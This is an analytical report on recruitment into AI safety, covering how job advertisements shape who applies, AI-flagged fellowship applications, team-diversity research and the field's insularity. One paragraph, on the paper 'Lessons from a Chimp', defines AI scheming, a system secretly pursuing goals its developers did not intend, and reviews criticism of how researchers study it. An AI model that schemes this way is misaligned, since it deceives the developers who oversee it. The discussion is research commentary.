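Almost everyone answered a question about why they chose their research area. Mentors ranked about 150 (9.7%) of the 1,546 people whose answer looked entirely human-written and 22 (5.1%) of the 430 whose answer the detector flagged. If MATS had rejected everyone with a flagged answer, it would have had a fifth less to read but lost about one in eight of the people its mentors ranked.

Employers who respond to mass applications by telling doubtful readers not to apply will probably deter the wrong people. Someone who sends out a hundred machine-written applications puts almost no effort into each and has no reason to consider whether they are good enough. The readers most likely to obey the warning are those who would have spent an evening on the form. A short task that applicants must complete live would deter more mass applicants and burden everyone else about as much.

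### Accounts from job-seekers and recruiters

Career changers have written posts about trying to get into AI safety. Their accounts show how the process looks to outsiders, but not how common each experience is, because people mostly write such posts when something has gone unusually well or badly.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is by a freelance web designer who had spent about six months looking for paid work in the field. In AI safety, a generalist usually means someone who does neither research nor policy but has another useful skill, such as design, management or recruiting. Marais redesigned websites for two organisations as a volunteer, took courses, went to conferences and treated her paid work as a side project. Advisers kept telling her that the field needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no contract.

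Marais worried that others would give up sooner, and that people who care about the cause and must work unpaid to get a paid job are easy to exploit. Karen Maria Alston, who had taken a similar route, asked in the comments whether the field was selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais thought this might be partly appropriate, since the field's funding is itself uncertain, but neither savings nor self-assurance is a measure of ability.

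Another commenter suggested that organisations should ask for "highly skilled" generalists, to be honest about how high their standards are. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that he had considered several ways of conveying this and disliked them all. Putting "senior" in the title would discourage talented young people. Asking for a "highly skilled generalist" sounded pretentious and would in effect test candidates' self-confidence. Telling people to apply if they *can* do something would also test their self-confidence, unless he could describe an objective test. Telling them to apply if they *have done* it was easier to check but excluded anyone who hadn't done something very similar. If he relied on recommendations from trusted contacts, he would never hire from outside his circle.

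This is one recruiter's opinion, but it comes from practical experience, and he found no wording that avoided the problem. He has to choose between a requirement that readers can check and one that is broad enough to include unusual people. A commenter, Mark Aiken, gave an example of how an ordinary, more exact description can help. He wrote that he would apply for a job as an HR manager in a growing organisation, but would rule himself out of an HR specialist job that listed legal compliance across several countries, because he knew he lacked that experience.

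*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, and that it is unreasonable to expect someone established to leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. Its author prefers the approach of Praxis, a workshop whose organisers looked up the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade and invited them directly, so that nobody could rule themselves out by not applying.

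Organisers who invite people directly rely on their own idea of talent instead of the applicants' self-assessment, which leads to different mistakes. One commenter wondered whether brilliant debaters would persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy. The commenter defended some existing hurdles because they filter for commitment, but conceded that family responsibilities can stop even very committed people.

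### The dispute over "if in doubt, apply"

The argument against encouraging doubtful readers to apply is that they lose time and effort on applications that fail. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, described applying for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety and tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers. Most of the jobs had attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy had attracted more than 1,200. Ball wrote that if she were hiring, she might tell readers, "if you're not confident in your fit, save yourself the trouble". She later said that she had exaggerated out of frustration.

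An anonymous forum user, AnonSoothsayer, wrote more angrily that employers encourage people to spend hours on applications that the employers will never seriously consider. The user said employers should instead admit that they expect 1,000 hours of previous work in AI safety. The user also suspected, without offering evidence, that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive.

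Bella, who had run five hiring rounds at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied to Ball that people are bad at judging their own fit. She thought women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personalities were much more likely to "count themselves out". Her favourite candidates often had general strengths, such as judgement and organisation, which are harder to describe in an advertisement than specific skills, so a warning might deter them. Her rounds had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants.

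Ball replied that people who doubt their fit may be the best judges of it, and that recruiters shouldn't second-guess them. She mentioned that she was a woman from an ethnic minority herself. Research on self-assessment partly supports both views, since people's doubts contain some information but many doubters are wrong.

Several recruiters have agreed with Bella in print. In *More on Deferral*, Lawsen (2026) told undecided readers to apply for a round closing that May, and worried about not filling the jobs. Hobbhahn knew the odds were long but still thought the bar for applying was much lower than many people assume, especially those with impostor syndrome. His own rule had been to apply if he would accept an offer and expected to get through the first interview. He added that even this might be too strict.

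*Don't think, just apply (usually)* argues that people should usually apply without deliberating for long. A first form often takes between 30 minutes and two hours, and people can easily spend longer than that deciding whether to fill it in. Applying also doesn't commit them to the later stages or the job.

All this advice is about what is best for a single applicant. It can be right for each of 400 people applying for the same job and still waste most of their time, because only one of them will be hired. If a new applicant gets the job, most of what they gain in pay and satisfaction is lost by the person who would otherwise have been hired. The benefit to the world is the difference in how well the two would do the work.

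Anna Salamon's rule is to encourage a doubtful reader if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, and *c* can include the applicant's time as well as the employer's. Suppose an application takes $30 worth of the applicant's time and $20 worth of the employer's, so that *c* is $50. For *V*, a commenter on Ball's post cited a survey in which leaders of effective altruist organisations put the gap between their first and second choices for a junior job at a median of $50,000. On those figures, encouraging a doubtful reader is worthwhile if their chance of being the best candidate is more than 1 in 1,000. That is about a third of the average applicant's chance in a pool of 350.

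This argument depends on the $50,000 figure, though. Ball said she distrusted it because only seven people had answered the survey. Another participant pointed out that hiring is noisy, and that an employer who repeated the same round five times might get three or four different winners. In that case, the first choice is often no better than the second. If the true gap is $5,000, the doubter needs a 1 in 100 chance of being hired, which is higher than even the average applicant's.

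The invitation is therefore easier to defend when good candidates are scarce than when an employer already has several it would be happy to hire. Both situations exist, sometimes within one organisation. Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200 applicants for the job Ball described, but later, under its new name, it worried about finding three or four technical grantmakers. In animal advocacy, a recruiter told Ball that employers had to readvertise 18% of the jobs she classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

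Readers can't tell which kind of job they are looking at unless the employer says so. Able people may decide not to apply because they assume somebody better will, and if enough of them do this, the employer won't hear from anyone better.

### Why these figures can't isolate the effect of wording

Events outside the field can change its applicant pool much faster than editing an advertisement can. SPAR's applications rose by 150% in six months, and Kairos reports that many applicants cited recent news, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos or a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face. Uber's edited advertisements raised applications by only 7%. If SPAR had also rewritten its page during those six months, nobody could have detected a 7% effect by comparing the two rounds.

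It is also hard to isolate the effect of wording by comparing employers. Suppose one organisation writes a forbidding advertisement and gets 10% women, while another writes a friendly one and gets 30%. The first may be hiring interpretability researchers in Berkeley, and the second policy analysts who can work from home. Interest in the subject, the supply of people with the right training and the freedom to move would all differ, and any one of these differences could produce the gap on its own.

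Location matters even in a programme that tries to be flexible. MATS's *Winter 2026* page strongly encourages people to attend in person and leaves decisions about remote participation largely to mentors, though it offers the London office to people who can't get a visa for Berkeley. A parent who reads this, or an engineer who would have to accept half their current salary, may decide not to apply despite being confident in their ability.

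Networks affect who hears about a job. Lawsen offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, and Ball thought employers should exhaust their professional contacts before advertising. But Peter, a hiring manager, replied to Ball that networks form partly through bias and a preference for similar people, whereas anyone can enter an open hiring round. If an organisation hires mainly through its staff's contacts, the wording of its advertisements may have little effect on who works there.

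Ideas about what counts as AI safety may also affect who applies. In summer 2026, about three-quarters of MATS applicants selected the empirical track and only a fifth selected policy and strategy. A historian or biologist who has only seen the field described in terms of machine learning may not consider applying, in which case a sentence addressing applicants' doubts would not reach them.

In none of these cases do we know how many qualified people read an advertisement and did not apply. A field experiment could estimate the effect of wording without that number, and with 6,000 applications in total, SPAR would have a good chance of detecting an effect about as large as Uber's. It would be harder to detect a change in the number of applicants good enough to accept. With about 500 such applicants, enough to fill the available places, the numbers drawn by the two versions of the advertisement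 would have to differ by roughly a quarter for a single round to show the difference reliably.

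## From who is hired to what an organisation overlooks

A safety organisation has a blind spot if all its staff would miss the same danger, or if they would ignore the one colleague who noticed it. Critics fear that demanding recruitment messages create blind spots by changing who applies and therefore who is hired, since the staff determine which risks the organisation notices and which doubts anyone voices.

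Field experiments outside AI safety support the idea that wording can change who applies, and the applicant pool limits who can be hired. Researchers know much less about how the make-up of a staff affects what it overlooks, and the claim about blind spots depends on this link.

Critics also tend not to distinguish between differences in gender, discipline and confidence. An organisation might have few women, no psychologists or historians, or nobody who doubts their own ability. A team could be half women and still consist entirely of very self-assured computer scientists, so evidence about gender is a poor guide to discipline or confidence.

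### How staff become alike

An employer that advertises in demanding terms would end up with unusually self-assured staff even if it tested ability perfectly. Suppose an employer hires only people whose ability is two standard deviations above the average reader's. A mild advertisement attracts the half of readers who rate themselves highest, and a demanding one attracts only the top tenth. In the applicant model, if *r* is 0.3, people hired through the mild advertisement rate themselves on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and those hired through the demanding one rate themselves 1.8 above. The two groups are equally able, but about two-thirds of the people hired through the mild advertisement would have been too modest to answer the demanding one.

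The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that the people in an organisation grow more alike over time through attraction, selection and attrition. Jackson and Chung describe this cycle in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008). People are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations pick applicants who resemble their staff, and people who turn out not to fit leave.

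Departures can matter as much as recruitment. Suppose a third of a team's recruits are modest, and 20% of modest staff leave each year compared with 10% of everyone else. If this continues, modest people will eventually make up only a fifth of the team.

The evidence for the attraction step is mixed. In the experiment reported in *Do People Make the Place?*, participants chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but not in any of the other needs measured, which the paper calls "only weak support" for the theory. Need for achievement resembles the ambition that a demanding message appeals to, but because several needs were compared, the one difference could be due to chance.

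Colleagues may also become more alike after they are hired. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (2025) describes research suggesting that jobs shape people's personalities as well as attracting certain personalities. An outsider who meets a very confident safety team therefore can't tell whether its advertisements attracted confident people or the work made them confident.

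### Confidence and influence in groups

People who overrate themselves seem to gain standing among their colleagues. Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported six studies of this in a 2012 paper, *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*. In one, 242 business students in project teams marked the names they recognised on a list of historical figures, events, books and poems. The researchers had invented some of the names, such as "Queen Shaddock". The students who claimed to recognise the most invented names had the highest status in their teams at the end of the semester. In another study, overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent to others.

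An earlier experiment by Anderson and Gavin Kilduff came closer to measuring control over a group's decisions, which is different from status. They gave small groups of students mathematics problems to solve together. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anybody had proposed. Students also overestimated the competence of group members with dominant personalities. Dominance and self-assurance are different traits, though people who have one often have the other.

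These were student groups that worked together for a semester at most. Researchers who share an office for years see whose predictions fail, which should weaken the effect. The experiments also concern differences within a group, so they don't show that uniformly confident teams make worse decisions, since nobody on such a team gains an advantage from being confident. The results are more worrying for a team with nine confident members and one modest specialist, who may notice a danger and fail to persuade anyone.

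An employer that hires people who notice different hazards, but often dismisses their warnings, could miss more hazards than one that hires similar experts. Suppose three very able reviewers think alike, so they all spot the same 80% of hazards and miss the same 20%. Three less able reviewers each spot only 50%, but their mistakes are unrelated, so all three miss a hazard just 12.5% of the time. The varied team is safer if its members act on every warning. But if each warning has an even chance of being dismissed, the varied team misses 42% of hazards and the uniform team 30%, because all three members of the uniform team warn about each hazard they spot, and one warning is enough.

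### What studies of teams have found

Hundreds of studies have examined how team diversity relates to performance. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The last column of the table converts its correlations in the same way as for self-assessment, assuming bell curves.

| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Correlation with performance | How often the more diverse of two teams does better |
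|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender and age | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education and subject of degree | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Length of service and function | 0.042 | 51.3% |

All three averages are positive but negligible. An earlier meta-analysis, by van Dijk and colleagues in 2012, found averages of −0.02 for demographic diversity and 0.05 for job-related diversity. The true average for demographic diversity may be slightly below 0.014, because journals seem to have published clearly negative results less often than clearly positive ones.

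Results vary widely around these averages. In most settings, the correlation between demographic diversity and performance probably lies between about −0.18 and 0.21, so the more diverse of two teams might do better 44% of the time in one setting and 57% in another. Diverse teams have more knowledge to draw on, but they may split into factions. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis of 38,304 teams, found that members of demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort one another into social groups.

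Wallrich and colleagues found that diversity of gender and of degree subject both had tiny positive correlations with performance. Cognitive and job-related diversity were somewhat more helpful on complex tasks, which they defined as those requiring postgraduate education or extensive expertise, than on simple ones, but demographic diversity was not. A safety organisation therefore has slightly more reason to expect better work from hiring across disciplines than from hiring equal numbers of men and women, though fairness is a separate reason to care about gender balance. The analysis had no category for diversity of confidence, and results for the nearest one, personality, were inconclusive.

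Wallrich and colleagues had also planned to test whether diversity helps more when people feel safe to speak up, but too few studies had recorded whether people felt safe. This is unfortunate because the blind-spot argument is about voicing doubts.

Nearly half of the studies looked at management teams, and most measured ordinary results such as productivity. A safety team could be very productive and still overlook one disastrous flaw. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly argues that safety research has to rule out rare catastrophic failures, which are hard to judge from an AI model's average performance. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against promising that diversity will raise a team's general performance, but weak evidence about whether it prevents rare oversights.

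### The claim that diversity trumps ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem and a computer simulation that many people have cited as proof that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. If that were true of hiring, employers would be wrong to rank applicants by ability and hire the top few.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a small example from *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). A problem has four possible answers, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Three people, called Ann, Ben and Cal here, each know how to improve some answers.

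- Ann can turn the 0.25 answer into the 0.5 one, and the 0.75 answer into the best one.
- Ben can only turn the 0.5 answer into the 0.75 one.
- Cal can only turn the 0.25 answer into the 0.5 one.

Starting from a random answer, Ann ends up with 0.75 on average, while Ben and Cal each end up with about 0.69. Two copies of Ann would do no better than one, because both get stuck at 0.5. But Ann and Ben together always reach the best answer, because Ben can get past that point. Ann and Cal together still average 0.75, even though Cal is as able as Ben and also differs from Ann.

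Hong and Page's theorem assumes that somebody in the pool can always improve on any answer except the best one, so a team that includes everyone always succeeds, while a team of copies of the best person sometimes fails. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem shows little more than this. With six problem-solvers, it compares fifty random picks from the six, repeats allowed, with the best fifty of 10,000 such picks. The first group almost certainly includes all six people, and the second is almost certainly fifty copies of one person. Since employers can't clone applicants, she concluded that the theorem has no implications for hiring.

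In their simulation, which didn't need clones, Hong and Page created 6,840 simple search procedures and found that ten chosen at random outperformed the ten best. Thompson reproduced this, but when she chose groups to be as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, was responsible for the original result.

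Page defended the work in a letter to the same journal, and Daniel Singer answered Thompson more fully in a 2019 paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Singer argued that diversity does explain the simulation's result, and that the dispute shows that researchers need to define diversity carefully. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, then found that the result depends on how random the problem is, and advised against reading it too broadly. Their finding makes sense, because someone who does well on a completely random problem may just have been lucky, while skill on a more orderly problem should carry over to similar ones. Romaniega, who also rejects Page's reply, changed the theorem's assumptions to ones he considers more realistic, and found that ability then matters much more than diversity. He still regards diversity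 as one important factor among others.

The point that survives is modest. As Mayo-Wilson says in comments on the debate, choosing the best individuals isn't *always* the way to build the best team. A relay coach should pick the four fastest runners, but not every team works like a relay. An employer can't learn from this how much ability to give up for variety. To recognise that Ben is the person Ann needs, the employer has to know where Ann gets stuck.

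### AI safety's intellectual culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the main study of how people in AI safety form their beliefs. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, concern about existential risk, and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues looked at online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, choose a career in the field because of what the group reads, and then write for the forums that recruited them.

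This looks like Schneider's attraction step, but it concerns shared beliefs rather than self-assurance, so a very modest person could follow the same path. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, raised a related worry from inside the field that people whose goal is to recruit have less incentive to check whether their arguments are solid.

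Publication records also suggest that AI safety researchers work mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. But the division isn't total, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) likewise warns against treating the two as opposing camps. It also relays reports that safety researchers at ethics conferences questioned people so directly that their hosts felt interrogated. Bringing different people together may achieve little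 if they dislike each other's way of arguing.

Some critics go further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the community dynamic but insular, and cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace its ideas to eugenics. Many safety researchers reply that Gebru and Torres lump together movements with quite different beliefs. Even if the ideas did come from eugenics, that wouldn't show what the people who now hold them are overlooking.

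*The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes a more practical case for bringing in outsiders. It appeared in *Transformer*, an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. The essay argues that the field has long preferred private conversations with executives and policymakers to public engagement, and that it won't get the laws it wants without broader support. It also says that people AI already harms, such as women targeted by deepfakes and poorly paid content moderators in Nairobi, are among the least represented in the field. Some insiders share the concern about insularity. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts about the community's mistakes, "being too insular" was one of the main complaints.

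One commenter on Transformer replied that giving priority to the most affected people makes no sense when the threat is extinction, "which maximally impacts everyone". This is a good answer to an argument about whose interests count, because if everyone would die, no group can claim representation on the grounds that it has more to lose.

It doesn't address the argument that people who face the same danger may notice different routes to it. A content moderator might know how users get round a filter, and a former safety inspector how companies hide accidents. Neither the essay nor the comment establishes whether such people would improve a safety team's judgement, which is an empirical question. The essay is mostly about political influence. It quotes the commentator Anton Leicht, who worries that a popular movement would drop extinction risk in favour of other causes and damage the field's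 reputation for expertise.

Two other commenters described what happens to outsiders who do get hired. One wrote that colleagues make you feel "crazy or ostracized" if you don't share their pessimism. The other complained that the culture wastes outsiders' skills even after they have taken courses and volunteered to get in. Two anonymous comments can't show that these experiences are common, but if they are, the field may lose unusual people after hiring them, however it words its advertisements.

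### Looking for a danger the field missed

To show that recruitment caused a blind spot, someone would need to identify a real mistake, show that a person with a different background would probably have caught it, and show that recruitment had kept such people out. No well-established case meets all three conditions, and the strongest examples each meet one or two at most.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a clear theory. Summerfield and colleagues thought people studying scheming risked making the same mistakes, partly because many of them belong to a close-knit community that already expects dangerous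 AI.

Summerfield and his eleven co-authors were warning about weak methods, not showing that the danger is imaginary. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so the criticism came from inside the field. Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist, so the paper may be an example of a safety organisation benefiting from another discipline rather than suffering without one. The commenter on *Transformer*'s essay who wrote that extinction affects everyone also argued that Anthropic and Redwood Research have since demonstrated problems that early safety researchers predicted.

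Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is another possible example. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers from AI safety ignore mainstream academic work and so reinvent existing methods. If they are right, the field has wasted effort, which is different from overlooking a danger.

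Ethics researchers might say that the clearest case of something overlooked is the field's neglect of present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define AI safety as mainly about future catastrophes. But a researcher who knows about algorithmic discrimination and decides to work on something else hasn't overlooked it, though others may think the choice is wrong.

In a pilot study, Navaie looked for a habit that would let mistakes go uncorrected. None of the ten papers examined, all on making AI systems behave as intended, cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true proportion of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in some detail. That is an easy standard to meet, but it doesn't fit well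 with the idea that researchers are too self-assured to admit doubt.

### The case for small, like-minded teams

Muehlhauser wanted a few brilliant mathematicians who agreed about the danger, and there is a reasonable argument for such a team. Its members don't have to debate whether the problem exists, and they can use one another's results without long explanations. On a very hard problem, one exceptional person may also achieve what ten good ones can't. In *Transformer*'s article on insularity, the independent researcher Alex Altair says it is much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet a stranger. Speed also matters if researchers think they have only a few years.

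*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, summarises earlier research in its introduction as showing that individual ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems, while diversity matters more when a group has to estimate a quantity. Safety organisations do both kinds of work. Proving a theorem about a model's behaviour is a mathematical problem, while judging how likely a model is to help a terrorist is more like estimating a quantity. An employer could sensibly recruit for exceptional mathematical ability on one team and for a range of backgrounds on another.

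The idea that hard problems require similar people has less support. Wallrich and colleagues found that differences in education and job function were, if anything, more useful on complex tasks. People can also agree that a problem is important while disagreeing about how to solve it, and they don't need a high opinion of their own talent to do either.

Like-minded teams may be less of a problem if the teams differ from one another. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) uses a computer model of people solving problems in groups. In the model, groups did best when they mixed people with different abilities. But when people differed in what they knew, grouping similar people worked best in the long run, because it stopped the whole network from settling on the same ideas.

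If AI safety works like their model, ten organisations that each have a different set of assumptions could be better than ten that each contain the same mixture. The field's shared forums, funders and training programmes would then be a bigger concern than uniformity within any one team. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that 2024 was a record year for new organisations, which should make it easier for different approaches to survive. But new organisations that recruit from the same fellowships with similar advertisements may still share most of their assumptions.
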